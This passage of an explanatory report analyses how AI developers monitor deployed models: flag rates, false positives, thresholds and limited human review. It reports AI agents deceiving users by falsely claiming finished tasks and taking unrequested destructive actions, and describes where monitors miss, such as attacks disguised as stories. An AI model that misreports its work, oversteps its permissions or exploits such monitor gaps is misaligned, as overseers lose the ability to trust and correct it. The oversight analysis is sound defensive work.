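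The sample of 21 is also small. Repeating each classification ten times shows how consistent the monitor is but adds no new kinds of case. Even if the monitor had caught all 21 every time, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate would be about 13%. The same monitor's recall on two test sets, OAI-repo-sabotage and BashArena, was 100% and 99.1%, respectively, so results on test sets like these can be a poor guide to how it will do on borderline real cases.

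The definition of misbehaviour can change false-positive rates just as much. Pramod and colleagues created versions of their harmful sessions in which the agent refuses at the point where it would have begun to do harm. With most of the models tested, monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these sessions. The researchers count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful, but a developer looking for users who attempt misuse might count them as correct.

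Some disputes over labels surface only when someone investigates an odd result. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's low score (0.868) on a test for hateful content to requests to translate hateful text, which did not break its policies. Benchmark builders can avoid these disputes by leaving out unclear cases. For specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in how a task is scored, Yang and colleagues labelled a response as misbehaviour only if two experts agreed. They also kept only tasks for which they could construct a clear innocent counterpart. This makes the labels more reliable, but the test is probably easier than live traffic.

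### Why the flag rate is not the base rate

By counting a monitor's flags on live traffic, a developer can put an upper limit on its false-positive rate without any labels. False flags cannot outnumber all flags, so when misbehaviour is rare, the false-positive rate is at most about equal to the flag rate. OpenAI had its coding-agent monitor rate new turns that the company's models generated from points in past internal sessions. The monitor rated about 0.01% of these turns at severity 3 and none at severity 4, so its false-positive rate at the severity 3 threshold is unlikely to be much above 0.01% on such traffic.

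The flag rate reveals much less about how common misbehaviour is. The invented monitor flags about 1% of sessions when only 0.001% are bad, so reading its flag rate as the base rate would exaggerate misbehaviour a thousandfold. If the developer knows the recall r and the false-positive rate f, the formula for the flag rate can be solved for the base rate π:

π = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening, estimates the base rate from the flag rate. It subtracts the flag rate expected if all traffic were innocent, then scales up the remainder to allow for misses. With the exact flag rate of 1.00089%, a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, it gives the correct base rate of 1 in 100,000, or 100 bad sessions a day.

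The result is extremely sensitive to f. If the developer used 0.99% for f instead of 1%, the formula would give about 1,220 bad sessions a day, while 1.01% would give about minus 1,020. The developer would need to test the monitor on about 3.8 million innocent sessions to estimate f to within 0.01 percentage points, and even that margin is ten times the base rate. An error in recall changes the result much less. Assuming 45% instead of 90% would only double the estimate.

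A violation rate reported to many decimal places can still consist mostly of grading errors. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, even without the company's other safeguards. That implies a violation rate of 0.0466%, or about 1 in 2,100. If an automatic grader produced this figure and wrongly marked 0.04% of acceptable outputs as violations, about 86% of the apparent violations would be false. If it wrongly marked 0.05%, correcting for those errors would give a violation rate below zero.

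When most flags are false, it is usually better to have reviewers read a random sample of them. Multiplying the flag rate by the share of sampled flags that prove true gives an estimate of how often the monitor catches real misbehaviour. False alarms don't distort this estimate if the reviewers' labels are right. Only about 1 in 1,100 of the invented monitor's flags is true, so reviewers would have to read about 11,000 flags to find ten real cases. The estimate would still leave out any misbehaviour the monitor missed.

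### The deception monitor in OpenAI's GPT-5 report

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning to detect deception. An answer counts as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or what the model did, for example by claiming that it finished a task when it had not. OpenAI reports that the monitor has a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%. On conversations representative of production traffic, it flagged about 4.8% of responses from the older o3 model and 2.1% from a nearly final version of gpt-5-thinking.

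OpenAI estimated the monitor's 81% precision and its recall on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. The recall may carry over to real traffic if the deceptive examples resemble real ones. Precision also depends on what share of the conversations are deceptive, so 81% may not be the share of flags that were correct in real traffic.

If half of the internal set had been deceptive, the published precision of 81% and recall of 84% would imply a false-positive rate of about 20%. The monitor's false-positive rate on production traffic must have been much lower, because it flagged only 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses in total. So either less than about a tenth of the internal set was deceptive, or its innocent conversations were much harder to judge than those in production traffic.

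The table applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to the 2.1% flag rate, assuming that recall really is 84%.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated share of deceptive responses | Precision on this traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 2.0% | 81% |
| 1.0% | 1.3% | 53% |
| 1.5% | 0.7% | 29% |
| 2.0% | 0.1% | 5% |

Every row is consistent with the flag rate. Without a false-positive rate for production traffic, deception could have been almost as common as the flags or about twenty times rarer. OpenAI also notes that the total combines minor and more serious kinds of deception. In one category, gpt-5-thinking left out citations that its instructions required, but in many of these cases there were no relevant sources to cite. Whether such an answer is deceptive depends partly on how deception is defined.

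The comparison between the two models is more reliable than either estimate alone. If the monitor has the same recall and false-positive rate for both, subtracting one flag rate from the other removes the false alarms. The difference of 2.7 percentage points implies that deception fell by a little over 3 points, whichever row of the table is correct. The proportional fall remains uncertain because it depends on the false-positive rate. Deception fell to less than half its earlier rate if there were no false positives, and to about one twenty-eighth if the false-positive rate was 2%.

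Even the difference is reliable only if the monitor makes the same errors on both models. In the later GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI found more fabricated facts than with GPT-5.4 Thinking, but suspected that part of the increase was false, because removing personal details from conversations may have caused false alarms and may have affected the two models differently. OpenAI also compared production data from GPT-5.4 Thinking with the same model's new answers to the same kinds of prompts. The measured rates of misbehaviour differed, and OpenAI concluded that its estimates were probably meaningfully biased.

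### Sampling traffic that the monitor did not flag

Reading flagged sessions can't reveal what a monitor missed. A random sample of all traffic could include some of the misses, but if only 1 in 100,000 sessions contains misbehaviour, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any. As a compromise, the developer can use weighted sampling, which selects suspicious sessions more often but gives every session some chance of selection. The developer then corrects for the uneven chances, so a session that was 20 times as likely to be chosen as another counts one-twentieth as much.

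Pinterest uses this method on its image-sharing platform. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the daily share of views that went to content that broke a given policy. The system samples items, and each item's chance of selection depends on how many views it received and on a risk score from the company's existing safety models. A small constant added to the score keeps that chance above zero even for items that appear harmless. A language model then labels the sampled items, and specialists check some of its decisions.

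The risk score affects which items the labeller examines and how much each counts, but not the label. Changing the safety models therefore should not shift the estimate, though poor scores make it less precise. When Pinterest updates a model, it checks this by running the old and new scores side by side. It also found that its estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, so those reports would have been a poor substitute for sampling.

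Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas at Pinterest, weighted sampling found 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. With between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% from the average. The company keeps its violation rates confidential, but they must be much higher than 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 100,000, 10,000 labels with an elevenfold gain would yield about one violation a day, which is too few to detect a 5% change.

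Label errors also limit how accurately violations can be measured. If the labelling model wrongly marked 0.1% of acceptable items as violations, 100,000 labels would include about 100 false violations. Dobi and colleagues offer the Rogan–Gladen formula as an optional correction, but in practice they prefer to keep the main figure simple and track the labeller's error rates over time. They report that label quality and changes in the mix of content often affect the daily figures more than sampling error does. Collecting more labels does not help when label quality is the problem.

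On the invented service, weighted sampling would measure the flagged traffic well but the misses badly. Suppose the developer labels 5,000 of the roughly 100,000 flagged sessions and 5,000 of the 9.9 million unflagged ones. The flagged sample would contain four or five bad sessions. Each sampled session represents 20 flagged sessions, so this gives a rough estimate of the 90 bad sessions the monitor caught. The unflagged sample would almost certainly contain none of the 10 it missed.

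If a sample of 5,000 unflagged sessions contains no misbehaviour, the rule of three implies only that fewer than 0.06% of all unflagged sessions are bad. That could still mean nearly 6,000 missed sessions a day, so recall could be anywhere from 1.5% to 100%. If the sample did contain one bad session, which is unlikely, that session would represent 1,980 others and the estimated recall would fall to about 4%. Dobi and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem, in which a few heavily weighted items can dominate a day's estimate when violations are very rare.

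A developer can find more missed cases by drawing more of the unflagged sample from sessions that scored just below the threshold. This works only if the missed sessions scored higher than ordinary traffic, which is unlikely when the misbehaviour fits none of the monitor's known categories.

### Rates among flagged sessions

Developers sometimes avoid the problem of unflagged traffic by reporting how often a behavior occurs among flagged sessions. Anthropic, for example, reported serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm scored at least 7 on a severity scale from 0 to 10, where 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a production database. The gap between the two modes appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training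 and analysis.

These percentages could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 20 of them seriously harmful, and the pipeline flags all 20. If it flags 317 manual-approval sessions and 833 auto-mode sessions in total, the seriously harmful share of flagged sessions is 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. Auto mode appears safer only because the pipeline flagged more sessions that were not seriously harmful. That could happen if auto-mode sessions were longer, giving the pipeline more actions to flag, or if the pipeline flagged attempts that auto mode had already blocked, since those sessions would look suspicious but contain no completed harm.

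If the pipeline instead flagged a smaller share of auto-mode sessions than of manual-approval sessions, the real difference between the modes would be larger than the published one. To compare all sessions, a reader would need to multiply each percentage by that mode's flag rate, which Anthropic does not report, and allow for harmful sessions that the pipeline missed. Even then, the mode might not explain the difference, because users who chose manual approval may have been working on riskier systems.

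## Where should the threshold go when human review is limited?

A developer who knows roughly how well a monitor performs still has to choose its threshold. Lowering the threshold adds sessions with lower scores to those already flagged. If the scores are informative, a smaller share of the added sessions are bad, so reviewers have to go through more sessions to find each additional bad one than they did at the stricter threshold.

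### One monitor at three thresholds

The invented service handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are bad. Suppose the developer can run one monitor at any of three thresholds, and a person needs five minutes to review each flag.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | True flags a day | False flags a day | Precision | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 0.01% | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% | 88 |
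| Middle | 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 10,000 | 0.8% | 840 |
| Lenient | 95% | 1% | 95 | 100,000 | 0.095% | 8,300 |

If each reviewer works eight hours a day, the strict threshold needs 11 people, the middle one 105 and the lenient one about 1,040.

The strict threshold takes 21 reviews per catch. Moving to the middle threshold adds 30 catches and about 9,000 reviews, or 300 reviews for each extra catch. Moving from there to the lenient threshold adds only 15 catches and about 90,000 reviews, or 6,000 for each extra catch. The average at the lenient threshold is about 1,050 reviews per catch, far below the 6,000 needed for each of the last 15.

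### When is a review worth its cost?

Let p be the probability that a flagged session is bad, c the cost of reviewing it, and B the loss that a catch averts. The developer pays c whether or not the session is bad, and averts a loss of B with probability p. The average gain from a review is therefore pB − c, which is positive when

p > c/B

Suppose a review costs $10 and a catch prevents a loss of $100,000 (both figures are invented). A review is then worthwhile if the session has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being bad. At the lenient threshold, about 1 flag in 1,050 is true, so an average catch costs about $10,500. Even the last 15 catches cost $60,000 each, less than the loss each prevents. On these figures, the lenient threshold is the best of the three, although more than 99.9% of its flags are false.

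A monitor with low precision can therefore still be useful. A developer who required at least half of all flags to be true would have to reject even the strict threshold, where a catch costs $210.

The developer has to apply the rule to the flags that a lower threshold adds, because an average over all flags can hide that the added ones aren't worth reviewing. If a catch averted only $50,000, the break-even probability would be 1 in 5,000. Of all the lenient threshold's flags, 1 in 1,050 is true, which is above break-even, but of the 90,000 flags it adds to the middle threshold's, only 1 in 6,000 is true, which is below it. After paying for reviews, the developer would gain about $3.9 million a day at the middle threshold and $3.75 million at the lenient one. The lowest-scoring of the added flags are probably the least likely to be true, so the best threshold may lie between two of the settings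 in the table.

### What could change the answer

The loss averted, B, is the hardest input to estimate. Nobody has a reliable figure for the expected damage from one conversation about a pathogen, and estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand. B is smaller than the expected damage if the user could get the same help elsewhere, or if reviewers open the case after the harm is done.

The probability p is also uncertain because it depends on the base rate. If the service had 10 bad sessions a day instead of 100, each extra catch at the lenient threshold would take about 60,000 reviews and cost $600,000, and the middle threshold would be better.

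Reviewers also miss some of the bad sessions they read. If reviewers recognise only a share s of these sessions, reviewing a bad session averts a loss of sB on average instead of B, and the break-even probability rises to c/(sB). If s is one half, the break-even probability doubles to 1 in 5,000, and the lenient threshold's extra flags are no longer worth reading.

The simple rule also leaves out the harm to innocent users. At the lenient threshold, strangers read about 100,000 innocent conversations a day. If false alarms were spread randomly, a person with one session a day would have a 97% chance of having at least one conversation read in a year, compared with 31% at the middle threshold and 4% at the strict one. In practice, false alarms fall mostly on people whose ordinary work resembles misuse. If the developer also suspends the session until someone has reviewed it, the user loses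 service too.

To include these costs, let d be the harm a false alarm does to the user. A review is then worthwhile if p exceeds (c + d)/(B + d). If d is $10, the break-even probability again doubles to about 1 in 5,000. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) use a rule of the same form for OpenAI's automatic code reviewer, which comments on proposed software changes. They want the expected saving from a correct comment to outweigh the cost of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm.

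Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall from their code-checking tool in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. Programmers change their code in response to about 53% of the tool's comments. This tradeoff suits an optional tool that looks for common mistakes. Users usually can't switch off a misuse monitor, and misuse is far rarer than bugs, so holding the monitor's flags to a similar standard could leave an AI developer with almost no monitoring.

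Finally, a developer may not have 1,040 reviewers, even if hiring them would be worth the cost. Recruiting and training that many people would probably raise the cost of each review above $10.

### Working to a fixed review budget

A team with a fixed review budget reads the highest-scoring sessions first and stops when its time runs out. A team of 105 people can read 10,080 flags a day, which corresponds to the middle threshold. If more sessions share the top score than the team can read, it can choose among them at random.

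Pramod and colleagues argue that review capacity, rather than a precision target, determines a monitor's threshold in practice. They limit the share of innocent traffic that people review, whereas some earlier research limits the share of all traffic. The two limits are almost the same when misbehaviour is rare, so a developer can set the threshold from the scores of innocent sessions alone, without knowing the base rate.

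The cost rule requires the base rate, but it can show whether the review budget is too small. With the original figures, reviewing the next 90,000 flags beyond what the 105-person team can handle would cost $10 per flag and avert an average loss of about $17 per flag, so hiring more reviewers would save money.

A fixed budget works worst when misbehaviour suddenly becomes more common. If a faulty update raised the number of bad sessions from 100 a day to 10,000 and recall stayed the same, about 1 in 60 of the flags between the middle and lenient thresholds would be true, instead of 1 in 6,000. The team would find far more misbehaviour than usual but would still stop after 10,080 flags, even though further reviews had become much more valuable.

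*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a study of agents that falsely claim to have finished a task, measured how recall and precision change with the review budget. Its detector, a statistical classifier based on the words in each run, ranked runs on a customer-service benchmark. The last column below is calculated from the published results.

| Share of runs flagged | Recall | Precision | Reviews per extra catch |
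|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | about 3.5 |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | about 8 |

At the 10% flag rate, the 95% confidence intervals are 63% to 80% for recall and 40% to 60% for precision. Each extra catch takes more reviews as the review budget grows, as on the invented service, but the number stays far below 300 or 6,000 because the base rate of false claims was high, at about 7%.

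The study also reports that this detector found four to eight times as many false claims as the best prompted language model for the same number of reviews. That comparison is unfair to the language model, which was tested on a separate set with roughly 95 false claims and 105 real successes. Flagging 10% of that set can find at most about a fifth of the false claims, so the language model, which found 13%, could not have matched the detector's 72%. The detector still seems better at ranking runs, with an AUC of about 0.83 compared with 0.64 for the language model.

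Limits on review also matter when a language model does the reviewing. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) compared a language model that audited every action in an agent's run with one that audited only the actions selected by a simpler gate. After tuning, the gate cut the number of audits by about 71%. Recall fell from 81.5% to 72.8%, and the false-positive rate fell from 11.8% to 5.9%. The test set had only 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs, so the gated version caught seven fewer unsafe runs and raised four fewer false alarms.

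### Which flags to read first

Reading the highest scores first is the best use of limited review time only if every case takes equally long to review and every catch prevents the same amount of damage. Suppose one flag has a 1 in 10 chance of being spam that would do $100 of damage, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being weapons work that would do $10 million. The expected loss is $10 for the first and $1,000 for the second, but a queue ordered by probability puts the spam first. A better ranking uses pB/c, where p is the probability that the case is harmful, B is the damage that catching it would prevent, and c is the time needed to review it. For the same reason, a monitor that covers several kinds of misbehaviour may need a different threshold for each.

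*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on wrong answers instead of misbehaviour. The study used 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. One queue ranked answers by the estimated risk that they were wrong. The other ranked them by that risk multiplied by the severity of the suspected error and by how easily a reviewer could correct it from the available evidence.

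Both queues reached about 40% of the wrong answers, the most that 144 reviews could cover, but the risk-only queue included about 43 wrong answers that could be corrected from the evidence, while the other queue included about 102. The other queue also did better on this measure when only 5% to 30% of answers were wrong, though even 5% is far above the likely base rate of serious misuse.

Despite this gain, the second queue left more of the severe errors unread, because they were often hard to correct. In one run it reached none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding. Park and colleagues assigned severity and ease of correction themselves, by type of error, rather than measuring them with human reviewers. For a monitor, the nearest equivalent to ease of correction is whether a review can still prevent the harm. A queue that put preventable harm first would stop more harm in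 progress, but it might never reach evidence of a serious attack that had already succeeded.

### How Google DeepMind weighted its errors

Kramár and colleagues set thresholds for probes that detect cyber-attack requests to Gemini. They gave each error rate a weight, rather than estimating its cost in dollars, and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. They wanted the probe to almost never flag ordinary prompts, but accepted occasional flags on harmless security questions.

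The data they used to set the threshold contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so only the weights of 50 and 5 affected the threshold, though the weight of 2 counted in the final test score. With weights of 50 and 5, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if recall rises by more than ten percentage points for each point added to the false-positive rate.

These weights apply to rates, and innocent sessions vastly outnumber bad ones, so a false alarm does not count as ten times as bad as a miss. On the invented service, one percentage point of the false-positive rate is about 100,000 sessions, while ten points of recall are 10 sessions. One miss therefore counts as much as 10,000 false alarms, which happens to be the ratio of $100,000 to $10 in the earlier example. With the same weights and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a miss would count as much as only about 100 false alarms.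 A developer who fixes weights on error rates without considering the base rate may not realise what trade-off they imply.

Google DeepMind's researchers first gave misses a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many attacks. The probe they selected for further experiments had these results:

| Error | Miss weight of 1 | Miss weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.21% | 0.7% |
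| False alarms on short, harmless security questions | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks that a model had disguised as stories | 69.6% | 42.5% |

The weights also influenced which of 100 trained versions of the probe the researchers used, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. If the rates for ordinary prompts and short attacks applied to the invented service, the higher miss weight would add about 49,000 false flags a day and catch about eight more bad sessions. That is roughly 6,000 false flags per extra catch, the same ratio as moving to the lenient threshold. No company would want people to read all those flags, but the extra flags could be acceptable if another program handled most of them.

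Even with the adjusted threshold, the probe missed more than two in five of the disguised attacks. Catching many more with the same probe would probably require a far higher false-positive rate.

### Cheaper responses allow lower thresholds

A developer can also reduce what each flag costs. If the response to a flag is automatic, c falls to almost nothing, and the main cost of a false alarm is the inconvenience to the user. Suppose an agent's mistaken command would do $500 of damage on average. If each flag costs $10 because a person has to investigate, flagging is worthwhile only when the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 50. If a flag instead costs 5 cents in delay and computing, the break-even probability is about 1 in 10,000. (All these figures are invented.)

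Claude Code's auto mode works this way, and Anthropic calls the approach "deny-and-continue". After most false alarms, the agent only has to retry, but frequent ones can bring a session to its limit of 20 blocks. If auto mode used only its first pass, which flags 8.5% of harmless actions, a session of harmless actions would reach the limit after about 235 checked actions on average. With both passes, which together flag 0.4%, it would take about 5,000. If a session reaches the limit when nobody is available to ask, as in an automated job, auto mode ends the process, and the user may lose hours of work.

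Even though this response causes little disruption, Anthropic has not found it worthwhile to block everything that looks dangerous. In most of the misses it examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried changing the monitor's instructions to prevent such mistakes, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

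Milder responses also tend to prevent less harm. A refusal stops one action, and a hijacked agent can try another, whereas a person who investigates might end the session. Anthropic uses a still milder response when a separate probe finds what looks like a planted instruction in a tool's output. The agent still receives the output, but with a warning to be suspicious of it. A false warning does little damage, so the probe can give many of them, but a true warning helps only if the agent heeds it. Under the cost rule, a milder response reduces both the cost of a flag and the loss it averts, so the threshold should fall only if the cost shrinks by more.

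OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, describes a response between refusal and normal service. Codex, the company's coding tool, may send requests to an older model, GPT-5.2, if they resemble cyber misuse. A security professional whose request is wrongly flagged still gets a reply, though perhaps a less useful one. OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic, but it would repeatedly inconvenience people who work in security.

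OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a partial remedy, a programme that lets approved users do higher-risk security work with fewer interruptions. Misuse is presumably rarer among approved users, and false alarms do them more harm, so the cost rule supports a higher threshold for them. But an attacker who took over an approved account would also benefit from the higher threshold.

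## How well do people review flags that are mostly false?

A flag sent to a reviewer leads to action only if the reviewer recognises the misbehaviour. The recall of the whole process is therefore the monitor's recall multiplied by the share of flagged bad sessions that reviewers recognise. If the monitor flags 80% of bad sessions and reviewers recognise half of those, the process finds 40%. On the invented service at the middle threshold, reviewers would dismiss 40 real cases a day as false alarms, and the monitor would miss another 20.

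Reviewers also confirm some false flags. If they confirm 1% of the 10,000 false flags, they will have confirmed 100 innocent sessions along with the 40 real ones, so fewer than three in ten confirmed cases will be real. A developer who estimated precision from these verdicts would get 1.4% instead of 0.8%, and a monitor retrained on them would learn to treat the 40 wrongly dismissed sessions as innocent.

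### A test with 1,053 people

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it published an experiment on how well people catch an agent's dangerous commands. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked with the agent in a test environment and approved or rejected its commands. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

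The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, and the other numbers in this table can be calculated from that.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

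Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than auto mode alone. If the testers' errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They caught only 6, which suggests that the commands auto mode missed were also harder for people to recognise.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, while those who met it after 50 or more earlier prompts blocked it about 5% of the time. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit could explain the testers' drop, but so could differences between the testers, since each saw only one dangerous command. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start.

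The result can't be applied directly to professional reviewers. The testers were approving their own agent's commands while doing other work, with none of their own code at risk. A reviewer's whole job is to examine cases, and the monitor has already flagged every one. But every tester met a dangerous command, while a reviewer on the invented service might read hundreds of flags before reaching a real case. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. A tester who rejected every command would have scored 100%, and its article doesn't include how often testers blocked harmless ones.

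Anthropic still recommends that users check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the experiment, because the experiment measured what people do by default rather than what they can do when they know they are looking for danger.

### What approval rates show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence of that, because a user who reads every prompt carefully would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless.

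The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so a general reluctance to say no does not explain why they reject only 3% of commands. But plans may deserve rejection more often, because a user may reject a plan for taking the wrong approach even if they see no danger in it. To tell habitual approval from justified approval, researchers need prompts whose right answer they already know, as in the experiment with the testers.

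Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts are a burden. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether.

### Rare targets are easy to miss

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who search images for something. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes the original experiment, in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that imitated X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

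Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, objected that many of these misses were mistakes in pressing the response key. People who almost always answer "no" get used to answering too fast, and they missed fewer targets when they could correct their last response. Later work limited this explanation to easy searches. In harder searches, people still miss rare targets more often even when they can correct their answers, according to Chen and Howe's (2016) review of the evidence in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

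Rarity also seems to make experts miss more in their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, rising from about 0.3% to about 1% of mammograms. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% on average. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

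Besides the share of cancers, the two settings differed in that the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study. But they should have been more careful in the clinic, where the patients were real. The researchers deliberately included some cancers that an earlier reader had overlooked, so the 30% is not a normal miss rate.

Rarity mainly makes people demand more evidence before they say "yes". Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people shifted strongly towards answering "absent", by about 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable loss in their ability to tell targets from their background. The shift was not reliably smaller in professionals than in novices. The average shift is probably somewhat too high, because small studies reported larger effects.

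Few of those experiments tested rates below 1%, where most review queues would be. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, tested them using data from millions of searches. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of that work, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, game players looking for 78 kinds of illegal item found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players had also had less practice with the rarest items, so unfamiliarity may partly explain why they missed more of them.

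Reading a flagged conversation differs from searching a picture, and in some tasks rarity has the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time along a continuous scale, without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people broadened it to include milder cases. When they received feedback, they became stricter instead. Reviewers who decide whether requests are harmful are also sorting, often without feedback, so they might start to confirm innocent borderline cases as harmful. It is unclear from the laboratory results whether they would make this error more often than they would miss real harm.

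### Security analysts and false alarms

The job most like reviewing AI traffic is that of an analyst in a security operations centre, who checks alarms about possible attacks on an organisation's computers. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming.

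The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, and other estimates varied widely. One survey participant said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. Much of the 99% also consisted of what analysts call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects what it was built to detect but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold a drop table, apparently a kind of folding table, and each sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. A monitor that flags an authorised security tester also produces a benign trigger.

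The loss of trust that Axelsson expected after many false alarms is known as alarm fatigue. Alahmadi and colleagues recall the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target, where a detection tool raised an alarm about the malware. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues did not measure how many real attacks analysts miss, and they found that analysts who work for outside customers tend to err in the other direction, passing on many doubtful alarms to be safe. They also cite an earlier study in which analysts did not consider false positives a major problem.

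A small field test suggests that analysts can judge alarms fairly well when they give each one their attention. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre (SOC) real alarms from that centre. The employees judged 83% of cases correctly but seldom gave a correct justification, which makes it hard for a colleague to check a decision from the written reasons alone.

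### Planting known cases

Planted cases have the best evidence of any remedy. Airports already use software that inserts the image of a weapon or explosive into a real bag's X-ray, then notifies the screener that it was a test. For a developer, the first benefit would be measuring how often reviewers recognise bad sessions. If they recognise 50 of 100 planted ones, their true recognition rate on such sessions is between about 40% and 60%. The planted sessions must look like ordinary flags, or reviewers will learn to spot the test instead of the misbehaviour.

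Planting targets can also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with a T to every 250 ordinary ones, and showing students the answer after each added display, raised detection in the ordinary displays without increasing false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, detection rose from 68% to 76%.

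This seems to conflict with Caruso and colleagues' finding that immediate feedback makes the low-prevalence effect worse. But people who get feedback on every case are repeatedly told that there was nothing to find, while people who get feedback only on planted cases come to expect more targets. Becker and colleagues concluded that this change in expectation, not the feedback itself, produced the benefit.

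When every planted display contained the same one of the two letters, people got no better at finding the other. By analogy, planting requests for weapons advice might not help reviewers notice an agent that conceals its mistakes. It is also impossible to plant examples of misbehaviour that no one has thought of.

Planting also takes up review time. On the invented service, 0.8% of the flags at the middle threshold are true. To raise the apparent share to 10%, the developer would have to add about 1,030 planted sessions a day, which would increase the reading by a tenth. This may only make reviewers more willing to say "yes". Chen and Howe compared planting cases with having two people read each image, keeping the total workload the same. They used small groups of volunteers and simulated tumours. With planted cases, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and the researchers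 advised against a clinical trial.

### A second reader

Two reviewers tend to miss the same real cases. If each recognised half of them and their errors were independent, at least one reviewer would recognise 75%. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which two searchers together missed as many targets as the better of the two did alone. Becker and colleagues call the evidence mixed, because another study did find a benefit from using two.

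A second reader who reviews only the highest-scoring flags can be worth the time even if the benefit is small. At the strict threshold, the invented monitor raises 1,050 flags a day, 50 of them true, and a single reader per flag would recognise 25 of those. If a second reader reviewed all 1,050 flags and recognised only a tenth of the true ones the first reader missed, each extra catch would take about 420 reviews. Extending single reading to the middle threshold instead would take about 600 reviews per extra catch. The second reader can also be another program, which costs far less.

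### Rotation, rewards and better information

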